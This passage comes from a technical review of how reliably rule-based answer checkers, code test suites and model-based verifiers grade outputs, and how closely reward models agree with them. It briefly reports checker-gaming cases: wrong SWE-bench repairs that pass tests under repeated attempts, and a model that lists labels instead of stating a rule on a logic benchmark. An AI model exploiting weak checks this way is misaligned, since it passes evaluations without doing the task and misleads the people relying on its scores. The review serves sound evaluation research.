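The paper's headline figure, that rule-based checkers recognise only 86% of correct answers, is the VERL checker's average over the four mathematics datasets. The other two checkers average 92% and 93%.

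Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, was at least 98% in every case. A checker with high precision can still have a high false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, if few outputs are wrong. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify's precision was 98.8%, and roughly 18% of the outputs it didn't accept were correct. Together with the rejection rate above, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 2% and a Youden's J of about 0.86.

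Math-Verify also rejected a larger share of correct answers when they came from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hardest questions, which only strong models solve and whose answers are harder to match. If so, a checker understates the improvement from a weak model to a strong one. However, GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, so if it missed an equivalence, a checker that missed it too would be counted as right.

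Gupta and Joshi cite a much larger figure from an audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. That is a share of the rejected responses, whereas a false negative rate is a share of the correct ones. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and 38.5% of the 400 it rejects are also correct. It has rejected 154 of 754 correct responses, or 20%. If it had accepted 900 and the same share of the other 100 were correct, it would have rejected only 4% of the correct responses.

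Checkers' errors also tend to fall on the same questions. Another study in the survey found a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures on eight outputs to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of that. If a checker can't parse a question's reference answer, it may mark every correct output to that question as wrong.

### Testing checkers with answers that are equivalent by construction

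Xin measured false negatives without having people or a language model label the outputs. The method was to rewrite reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced, and then run each checker on the rewritten answer and the original, so any rejection is an error. The test covered four checker programs and 4,990 answers, 2,000 of them synthetic.

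Xin scored each program only on the answer forms it is supposed to handle. The last column below uses the paper's counts for the remaining forms to score all four programs on the same 31,266 rewrites.

| Program | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| String, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
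| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The string normaliser loses its lead in the last column because it rejected all sets and unreduced fractions, which are outside its stated scope. The program in the second row never rejected a correct answer, but it crashed or gave no verdict on the other 12.7%. The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites, so a report that an evaluation "used Math-Verify" is incomplete without the setting.

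Most of Math-Verify's failures were trivial. It accepts $\frac{1}{2}$ for $\frac{1}{2}$ but rejects the same fraction followed by a line break or a full stop, which is easy to remove. Changes to spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the LaTeX setting, but they also made up half of the rewrites. Math-Verify accepted about 97% of the other half in that setting. Real outputs don't contain these variations in the same proportions, as Xin acknowledges, so the percentages can't serve as error rates for a benchmark. They are better evidence of which faults a developer should fix first.

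Xin also tested for wrong acceptances by changing whole-number answers by one. Three of the programs rejected all the changed answers. The program with the numeric comparison rejected every one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. The cause is its relative tolerance of one in ten thousand:

$$\frac{|10{,}001-10{,}000|}{10{,}000}=0.0001$$

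The program's tolerance lets 10,001 pass when the correct answer is 10,000. The average error rate of 16% on these changed answers is misleading because it combines small numbers, where the program is reliable, with large ones, where it is useless. The tolerance makes sense for a rounded decimal but not for a counting problem, where being off by one is a common mistake.

Longer answers give rules more chances to fail. Aggarwal and colleagues list several pairs of equivalent answers that Math-Verify's approach couldn't match. In one, the reference is $-4n\mathrm{i}$ and the model wrote $-4in$, with the symbols in a different order and the imaginary unit in a different typeface. In another, both answers are the same infinite product, but the reference begins with "The generating function is" and uses $n$ as its index, while the model uses $m$. A developer can write a rule for each of these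 cases but will probably have to write another for the next question.

### Incomplete tests

Code tests fail in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong programs. For example, a program meant to return the largest number in a list might wrongly start its running maximum at zero and update it whenever it finds a larger number. It passes tests on the lists [3, 7, 2] and [5], correctly returning 7 and 5. But for [−4, −1] it returns 0, which isn't in the list. A test suite will miss the error if it has no list in which every number is negative.

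Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that an extended suite rejected. But when researchers inspected such cases, only about half the programs were wrong. The stricter suite also made errors, so the gap between two suites doesn't directly measure the weaker one's false positive rate.

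Tests for larger programming tasks can also accept wrong answers. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair faults in real software, and the projects' tests decide whether a repair works. On 28.5% of sampled tasks, an attacker with repeated attempts found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests, compared with 18.4% for a single attempt. These are shares of tasks whose tests can be exploited, and ordinary wrong repairs may pass much less often.

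Adding tests doesn't always help. When language models wrote more tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct reference repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it compares answers or runs code. For example, a numeric tolerance can make a mathematics checker accept wrong answers, and a badly written test can make a code checker reject correct ones.

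### Model-based verifiers

A language model can recognise that 45° and $\pi/4$ are the same angle without a special rule, so many developers use one to compare answers. Huang and colleagues tested several of these verifiers on the outputs described above, both alone and combined with Math-Verify, where the language model checks only the outputs that Math-Verify didn't accept. The results below are for Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the mathematics datasets. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts.

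| Grader | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision after Math-Verify | Recall after Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 98.8% | 87.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 94.8% | 72.1% | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 88.0% | 97.1% | 90.4% |
| xVerify-3B, trained to verify | 98.9% | 92.5% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| general-verifier, trained to verify | 98.0% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

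On its own, the small DeepSeek model rejected over a quarter of the correct answers because it overcomplicated some easy comparisons. Math-Verify handles those comparisons well, so the combination did better than either grader. But the combination can't correct Math-Verify's wrong acceptances, because answers that Math-Verify accepts never go to the language model.

These verifiers look less reliable in other tests. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on 500 problems from MATH, for a J of 0.50. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.90. The choice of language model matters, and some LLM judges even approve responses that contain no answer.

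Two benchmarks for model-based verifiers are named *VerifyBench*. The one by Yan and colleagues measures, among other things, how much models gain from seeing the reference answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built the other from 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered each question in about 4,500 tokens on average, and experts judged whether its answer matched the reference. They accepted "NaCl" for "sodium chloride", but marked a response wrong if it derived the right result and then stated a different final answer.

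The results below are for verifiers that received the whole response and could write up to 4,000 tokens before deciding.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Recall in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, trained to verify | 90.1% | 85.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4% | 75.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.1% | 93.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 90.3% | 70.7% |

About 45% of the outputs were correct, so these figures imply that xVerify-8B accepted about 6% of the wrong answers, Qwen3-14B about 11% and Qwen3-32B about 20%. xVerify-8B, the specialised verifier, has nearly the same accuracy as Qwen3-14B but makes quite different errors because it is stricter. In mathematics, it rejected almost half of the correct answers.

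A verifier's settings also affect its errors. When Qwen2.5-7B could write only eight tokens, its recall was 93.7% and its accuracy 83.5%. With a higher limit, recall fell by 18 points but accuracy by only one, because the model rejected more correct answers but accepted fewer wrong ones. The choice of benchmark matters even more. Qwen3-32B graded 95.8% of outputs correctly on Yan and colleagues' benchmark, where it also had the reference answer, and 84.7% on this one. Both benchmarks are called VerifyBench, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one it comes from.

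In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the model's final answer with the reference answer and measure the probability that the model itself gives each token of the reference after its own reasoning. This removes the need to compare two answers. The reward is the average of these probabilities minus the average without any reasoning, or zero if the difference is negative.

They average the probabilities because multiplying them makes the score depend too much on one unlikely token. Suppose the three tokens of a reference have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.18, and their ordinary mean is 0.54. If the first probability rises to 0.05, the geometric mean rises to 0.32, but the ordinary mean only to 0.55.

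This method can score free-form answers that rules can't match, but it measures something slightly different from correctness. An output with sound reasoning and a slip in its final answer can still score highly, because the method discards that answer. Yu and colleagues also note that no single threshold separates correct from incorrect responses, so a comparison with a checker needs a measure such as AUC. They used other language models to grade the models they trained, because rule-based scripts made errors on questions that weren't multiple choice.

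### How a faulty checker distorts the comparison

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and a checker rejects 60 of the correct ones but accepts none of the wrong ones. It passes 540 outputs and fails 460. A perfect reward model accepts all 600 correct outputs and rejects the other 400, so it agrees with the checker on 940 outputs, or 94%. If the researcher treats the checker as the truth, the reward model will appear to have accepted 60 of 460 wrong outputs, a false positive rate of 13%, although its real rate is zero.

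The distortion grows as the model that produces the outputs improves, even if the checker still rejects 10% of correct outputs:

| | 600 correct outputs | 900 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that the checker rejects | 60 | 90 |
| All outputs that the checker rejects | 460 | 190 |
| Agreement with a perfect reward model | 94% | 91% |
| Perfect reward model's apparent false positive rate | 13% | 47% |

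When most outputs are correct, a large share of the checker's rejections are mistakes. On easy benchmarks with strong models, the checker's errors alone could therefore make a reward model look very unreliable.

A reward model that repeats the checker's errors can also score higher in this comparison than a perfect one. If it learned from this checker's verdicts and now rejects the same 60 correct outputs, it agrees with the checker on all 1,000.

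A test suite with too few tests can accept wrong programs, which makes a reward model that correctly rejects them appear mistaken. If a suite accepts all 600 correct programs and 60 of the 400 wrong ones, a perfect reward model rejects 60 of the 660 programs labeled correct, for an apparent false negative rate of 9%.

### Adjudicating disagreements

Researchers can separate the two graders' errors by having people examine the outputs on which they disagree. Take the same checker and 600 correct outputs, but now with a reward model that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. If its errors are unrelated to the checker's, the results are:

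| Reward model | Checker | Outputs | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 486 | 486 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 94 | 54 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 54 | 54 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 366 | 6 |

Measured against the checker, the reward model has a false positive rate of 20% (94 of 460), twice the true rate of 10%. People then examine the 148 outputs on which the two graders disagree. Among the 94 that only the reward model accepted, they find that the checker wrongly rejected 54 and the reward model wrongly accepted 40. With these corrections, the reward model's false positive rate is 9.9% (40 of 406), and each grader's false negative rate is 9.1% (54 of 594). All three rates are close to the true 10%.

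The remaining error comes from six correct outputs that both graders rejected and nobody examined. This error grows if the graders tend to make the same mistakes. *TinyV* (2025), a study of false negatives in mathematics checking, gives an example of an equivalent answer that both Math-Verify and another popular checker reject. To estimate shared errors, people also have to examine a random sample of the outputs on which the graders agree.

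Aggarwal and colleagues adjudicated disagreements between Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that they used as a verifier. They took 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people judged each one, and the researchers kept the 168 cases on which both people gave the same definite verdict. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Graders' verdicts | Cases | Equivalent to the reference | Not equivalent |
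|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify accepts, o3 rejects | 93 | 5 | 88 |
| Math-Verify rejects, o3 accepts | 75 | 70 | 5 |

o3 was right in 94% of these cases and Math-Verify in 6%. The two figures have to add up to 100%, because exactly one grader is right in every disagreement. Math-Verify's 6% therefore isn't its general accuracy, which would also include the many answers that both graders judged correctly. Nor is 94% a general accuracy for o3. The researchers also dropped 32 cases in which people disagreed or were unsure, and these were probably among the hardest.

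The upper row shows that Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 answers, which is surprising because it almost never did so in Huang and colleagues' tests. The answers here were more complicated, including sets, matrices and piecewise functions, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers chose equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so the counts don't measure how common wrong acceptances are. Still, they show that near-perfect precision on short answers may not carry over to long ones.

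Aggarwal and colleagues also ran other verifiers on the 168 cases. General-purpose models did best, scoring from 92% for the small Qwen3-4B to 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. The specialised general-verifier, which had the highest recall in the Skywork-OR1 comparison above, scored only 83%. This reversal is a good reason to test a verifier on the kind of answer it will grade.

Adjudicators can be biased too, for instance if they know which grader accepted an answer. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a check that avoids this, in which two people compared 200 outputs with their references without seeing the verifier's decisions or the labels the researchers had assigned in advance. In an audit of 1,200 labelled cases, the same verifier wrongly accepted three outputs and wrongly rejected six. All six wrong rejections involved identical surfaces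 represented by different meshes. This error rate is much lower than those of the mathematics checkers, so careful calibration to a particular kind of output can make a checker more accurate.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A checker that compares only final answers can work perfectly and still pass a bad solution. To simplify 16/64, a student might cross out the 6 in both numbers and get 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid, and on 26/63 it would give the wrong answer, 2/3.

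Lucky guesses also pass the checker. If a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it scores 70% on average, and one in seven of its passes is a lucky guess. If it guesses on each of eight attempts at a question, it has a 90% chance of passing at least once.

Answer options can also help a model in ways other than lucky guessing. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions in a multiple-choice benchmark, the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 69.3% to 53.7%, and o3's fell from 69.1% to 57.2%. In one example, the Qwen model had found the right answer by working backwards from the options, but without them it made false assumptions and got the answer wrong. Some drop is expected because producing an answer is harder than choosing one, but a correct answer chosen from options is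 weaker evidence that the model can derive the result.

Sometimes the checker tests something other than what the task asks for. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule but checks only whether the output labels the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels instead of giving a rule.

Even for formal proofs, the proof-checking language Lean can establish only that a proof is valid for a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended question. An audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included vacuous statements, which a model can prove without solving the intended problem, and statements that no model could prove.

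If the score is supposed to measure reasoning, a reward model is right to give a low score to a correct answer reached by luck or bad reasoning, but a comparison with the checker would count that score as a false negative. Adjudicators need to read the full solutions to catch these cases, because they would agree with the checker if they saw only the final answers.

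## How often do reward models agree with checkers?

In a 2024 benchmark, the best reward model scored the correct output above a wrong one in 69% of pairs, and most of the others did so in about 60%. A year later, a much smaller open reward model reached 83% on the same benchmark. These figures are averages, and accuracy varies widely between tasks. A reward model that usually ranks two outputs correctly may still do badly when it must pass or fail a single output. Some of the disagreement comes from the checkers' own errors.

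### Correct and wrong answers from the same model

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark. One half consists of users' votes on which of two outputs they preferred. The other half, on correctness, uses five older benchmarks that have their own checkers. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and graduate-level science, MATH has competition problems, MBPP-Plus has short Python problems with an extended test suite, and IFEval has instructions that a program can check were followed.

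Four language models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) answered up to 500 prompts from each benchmark, 32 times per prompt. Each benchmark's checker graded every output. For MATH, the researchers added a symbolic solver so that trivial differences in notation wouldn't count as errors.

They then removed very easy and very hard prompts. If all 32 outputs are correct or all are wrong, a reward model can't choose a better one. They also dropped most prompts with under 10% or over 90% correct outputs, which leaves mainly those with 4 to 28 correct outputs. On a multiple-choice question, a few correct outputs may only mean that the model guessed the right letter after nonsensical reasoning. The final set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 outputs.

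Because of this filter, the results apply to questions that a model gets right some of the time. They don't estimate how often a reward model and a checker would agree over a whole benchmark, which usually includes many questions that the model always or never answers correctly.

For each prompt, Frick and colleagues sampled five pairs, each with one correct and one wrong output from the same model. The table gives pairwise accuracy for some of the graders.

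| Grader | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 59% | 79% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 81% | 63% | 86% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 55% | 68% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68% | 57% | 70% | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 57% | 65% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
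| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67% | 55% | 73% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 53% | 63% | 59% | 54% | 56% |
| Always prefers the longer output | 48% | 48% | 50% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

Reward models did best on mathematics and were close to chance on graduate-level science. Size did not reliably predict how well they scored, since the model with 340 billion parameters scored lower than one with 8 billion. The LLM judge's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. Claude's accuracy on MATH fell from 86% to 63% with a different standard grading prompt.

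The AUC results are similar. Athene-RM-70B had an AUC of 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, 0.76 on MATH, 0.66 on MBPP-Plus, 0.60 on GPQA and 0.59 on IFEval. But PPE first rescales the scores for each prompt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes the free constant for each prompt, so the AUC doesn't measure how well a single threshold on the raw scores would work.

Agreement also depended on which model wrote the outputs. Averaged over 13 reward models, the AUC was 0.62 for both Gemma and Llama, 0.58 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.57 for GPT-4o mini. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. But the filter also selected, for each model, the questions it sometimes fails, so GPT-4o mini's questions were probably harder too.

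The ranking of the reward models also changed. OffsetBias was second of the 13 on outputs from Claude 3 Haiku and tenth on outputs from Llama. A reward model chosen from a published ranking may therefore do much worse on another model's outputs.

### Below chance on code

The length baseline scored 31% on MBPP-Plus, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. But on coding requests in the other half of PPE, the same baseline agreed with 61% of users' votes. A reward model that learned from such votes to favour longer answers would tend to choose the wrong program on MBPP-Plus.

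InternLM2-7B-Reward fits this explanation. It agreed with 64% of users' votes on coding requests, but preferred the program that passed the tests in only 44% of pairs. OffsetBias, whose developers trained it on data meant to reduce such biases, agreed with fewer of the votes (60%) but preferred the passing program more often (74%). The explanation is unproven, because Frick and colleagues didn't report how closely each reward model's scores followed length on these programs.

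The way the researchers collected the programs may have contributed. Some models wrote almost the same program every time, so the researchers asked for comments explaining each part of the code, to make the outputs longer and more varied. Comments can affect a reward model's score but not the test results.

Chance variation can't easily explain why InternLM2-7B scored 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The roughly 2,500 pairs come from about 500 prompts, so the standard error is at most about two points. Nemotron's 49% is indistinguishable from guessing. By AUC, two smaller reward models also fell below 0.5, with Starling-RM-7B lowest at 0.40.

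### Precise instructions and mathematics in RewardBench 2

PPE takes its questions from public benchmarks, and Frick and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may have seen them in training. Malik and colleagues built most of RewardBench 2 from unreleased prompts that people had written to chatbots. Two of RewardBench 2's six subsets test judgments close to those a checker makes.

The Precise Instruction Following subset has 160 prompts, each a user's request to which the researchers added a constraint, such as avoiding a particular letter. Short programs called verifier functions tested whether outputs met the constraint. Each item combines one output that meets the constraint with three that don't. The researchers also read every item to make sure meeting the constraint hadn't made the answer worse in other ways.

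The Math subset has 183 prompts, ranging from school physics to college-level calculus. The researchers used a majority vote among outputs to identify the likely correct answer, then verified every item by hand because they considered automatic answer extraction too brittle. These labels should be more reliable than a typical checker's.

Random guessing would score 25% here. The scores are lower than pairwise accuracy would be because a grader that picks a wrong output may still rank the correct one above the other two. A score of 42% is compatible with a pairwise accuracy as high as 81%. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports pairwise accuracy for this benchmark instead. An older Skywork model gets 79.7% overall in that paper's tests and 71.8% under the original scoring, so the two kinds of figure aren't comparable.

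The next table uses the original scoring, with results from Malik and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues, who trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

| Grader | Precise instructions | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9% | 69.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 40.0% | 71.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 45.6% | 59.6% |
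| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 49.1% | 77.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 77.6% |
| The same, with recycled pairs added | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 as a judge | 41.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 61.9% | 89.8% |

With only 160 prompts, sampling error is up to about eight points in either direction, so small differences in the middle column mean little. But the scores are generally low. Claude Opus 4, a leading model when Malik and colleagues ran the test, picked the right output 42% of the time, while the verifier functions would score 100% by construction because they supplied the labels. There is little reason to use a reward model for a constraint that a program can test.

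### Newer reward models

Pairwise accuracy on the correctness half of PPE has risen a lot since 2024. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 68.3%, about the same as the original study's best reward model, which was more than a hundred times larger. Of the 8-billion-parameter versions, the Qwen one scored 75.1% and the Llama one 83.4%. Adding the recycled pairs raised the Llama version's score to 87.2%.

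Some of this gain could come from training data that overlaps with PPE's questions, because the Skywork team collected its 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Overlap is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the Llama version also had the highest overall score on RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts.

Two papers from 2026 introduce models with lower scores. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with a set of samples from a learned distribution, to represent disagreement between people. Their two models scored 63.8% and 62.5% on PPE correctness. The highest PPE correctness score in their September 2026 comparison was still 75.1%, from the 2025 Skywork model built on Qwen, and they didn't include the stronger Llama version.

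Zhang and colleagues report only a combined PPE score, which covers both correctness and agreement with users' votes. Their best model scores 64.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they used as a judge, scores 76.4%. Including the votes probably lowers both scores, because most graders that do well on correctness score lower on the votes.

### Why agreement varies between tasks

On mathematics, the language model that a reward model is built on matters more than the preference data it is trained on. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several language models on the same sets of preference pairs. On the Math subset, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen models are known to be strong at mathematics. Malik and colleagues found no clear trend for the preference data on this subset, although the data did matter for factuality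 and safety.

The Skywork results show the same effect. All the models were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but the Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Llama models with one and three billion on Math. This makes sense, since these reward models have no reference answer to compare with. Judging factual answers depends more on what the model has stored. From the smallest to the largest Qwen version, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 58.2% to 79.8% on Factuality, but only from 71.6% to 77.0% on Math. Two language models supplied the Factuality labels, so that subset compares reward models with LLM judges rather than with a checker.

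The similarity of the outputs matters too. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B is right on 95.1% of pairs in the original RewardBench, an easier benchmark from early 2024, but on only 64.4% in PPE's correctness half. When both outputs come from the same model, they tend to share a style and much of their reasoning, and the wrong one may differ only by a sign or a missed case. A reward model then can't find the right output by recognising the writing of a better model. The two benchmarks also use different questions, so similarity probably explains only part of the gap.

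Precise instructions are difficult for another reason. Preference data contains little information about them unless someone collects labels for that purpose. A person comparing two essays will notice which is clearer, but is unlikely to check either one for the letter u. In PPE's 2024 results, every reward model in the table above scored between 54% and 64% on IFEval, and larger models did hardly any better.

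Missing labels can't be the only cause. Reward models trained on the same 26 million pairs scored 45.6% on precise instructions when built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 49.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 66.2% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models is too large for sampling error, and its cause is unclear.

Agreement varies greatly with the difficulty of the question, even within one subject. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a model that graded without reference answers rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A developer who tests a grader on a weak model's outputs could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will work on a strong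 model's.

### Ranking is easier than passing or failing

A checker evaluates each output separately, whereas pairwise accuracy measures only whether outputs are ranked correctly. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), correct solutions to GSM8K problems scored about 25 on average, while the highest-scoring wrong solution to each problem averaged about 15.

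The same scores can be excellent for ranking solutions but mediocre for pass-or-fail grading. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of ten points implies a near-certain preference for the correct solution, but the averages don't show how widely individual scores vary. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 5. A threshold of 20 would then reject 16% of correct solutions and accept 16% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.68. If half of the variance comes from differences between problems, which affect both solutions to a problem equally, the reward model would still rank 98% of pairs correctly.

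RewardBench 2 tests part of this with a subset called Ties, whose questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A checker meets both conditions automatically because it gives every right answer the same passing score.

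Small reward models do much worse on Ties than at ranking one correct answer first. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 71.6% on Math and 34.0% on Ties, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 77.6% and 81.2%. Even a perfect score on Ties wouldn't guarantee a usable threshold, because the test doesn't compare scores across questions.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which proposes a way to train models with unreliable graders, uses three reward models as pass-or-fail graders in its experiments. A positive score counts as a pass and a negative score as a fail. The first two data columns below give the reward models' measured error rates, and the remaining columns are calculated from those rates.

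| Reward model | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | J | Estimated AUC | Estimated best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

The estimates assume that the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of the same width. For AceMath, accepting 2.0% of wrong outputs puts the threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the average wrong score. Rejecting 39.2% of correct outputs puts it 0.27 below the average correct score. The two averages are therefore 2.33 standard deviations apart. Writing $\Phi$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value,

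$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.05+0.27}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.95$$

With a threshold halfway between its average scores for correct and wrong solutions, AceMath would misjudge about 12% of each, and its J would rise from 0.59 to 0.76. If the bell curves are roughly right, AceMath separates correct from wrong solutions very well, and much of its poor result comes from setting the threshold at zero. The other two models would gain almost nothing from a different threshold because their scores for correct and wrong outputs overlap too much.

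These error rates also distort pass rates. If 60% of outputs are correct, the measured pass rate would be 37% with AceMath, 49% with the RLHFlow model and 67% with the code model. The code model gives the closest estimate, even though it is by far the worst at distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones.

AceMath may accept wrong outputs more often than its low rate in this test suggests. Gupta and Joshi point out that the wrong outputs were made by deliberately corrupting solutions, and that natural mistakes may be harder to detect. The test may also have included only 102 wrong outputs, since all four error rates for the first two models match whole counts out of 102, including 2 and 40 for AceMath. If so, a true rate of wrong acceptances of up to about 7% would be consistent with the result.

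### Do reward models that write a judgement do better?

A generative reward model can work through a problem before it gives a verdict, so it should have an advantage on questions with a right answer. PPE allows a comparison between users' votes and correctness. Liu and colleagues collected these results:

| Grader | Type | Agrees with votes | Agrees with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Discriminative | 64.2% | 64.4% |
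| J1-Llama-70B | Generative | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Discriminative | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| J1-Llama-8B | Generative | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Generative | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Discriminative | 77.3% | 83.4% |

Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the generative one leads by 2 points on votes and by more than 8 on correctness, as expected. Among the older 8-billion-parameter models, the discriminative one leads on both, and DeepSeek's generative model does better on votes than on correctness. The newer Skywork model scores higher than all of them without writing a judgement. These models were trained on different data, so the table can't isolate the effect of writing a judgement, but it shows that other differences can easily outweigh that effect.

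JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs with objective labels, gives cleaner evidence because Liu and colleagues report results for one model at several levels of effort, meaning how long it reasons before it answers.

| Grader | Knowledge | Mathematics | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 83.4% | 69.4% | 83.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 100% |
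| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6% | 89.3% | 75.5% | 78.6% |

Longer reasoning raised o3-mini's accuracy by about 20 points on reasoning questions and 17 on coding, but by only 4 or 5 on knowledge and mathematics. Longer reasoning helps a model trace a program step by step, but not deduce a fact it never learned. The reward model, which returns a score immediately, was 9 points better than o3-mini on knowledge and much worse on coding. The coding scores are consistent with a set of only 42 pairs, which would mean that o3-mini's perfect coding score covers few cases.

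The reasoning a generative reward model writes before its verdict also affects its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of one 8-billion-parameter model to compare two outputs. One version learned to cover many criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. Another learned to solve the problem first and then use its solution to judge the outputs on a few criteria. A third learned to use the first approach for preference questions and the second for questions with a correct answer. The researchers then trained all versions with reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching the labels. The results are averages over five benchmarks.

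| What the model learned to write | Preference, before RL | Correctness, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Many criteria | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| A solution first | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Either, depending on the task | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, each approach helped on one kind of question and hurt on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model's reasoning should match the task, but their later results only partly support this. After reinforcement learning, the version that solves the problem first scores the same as the broad version on preference and 6 points higher on correctness. Using both approaches adds only another point or two, so most of the benefit on questions with an answer key comes from solving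 the problem.

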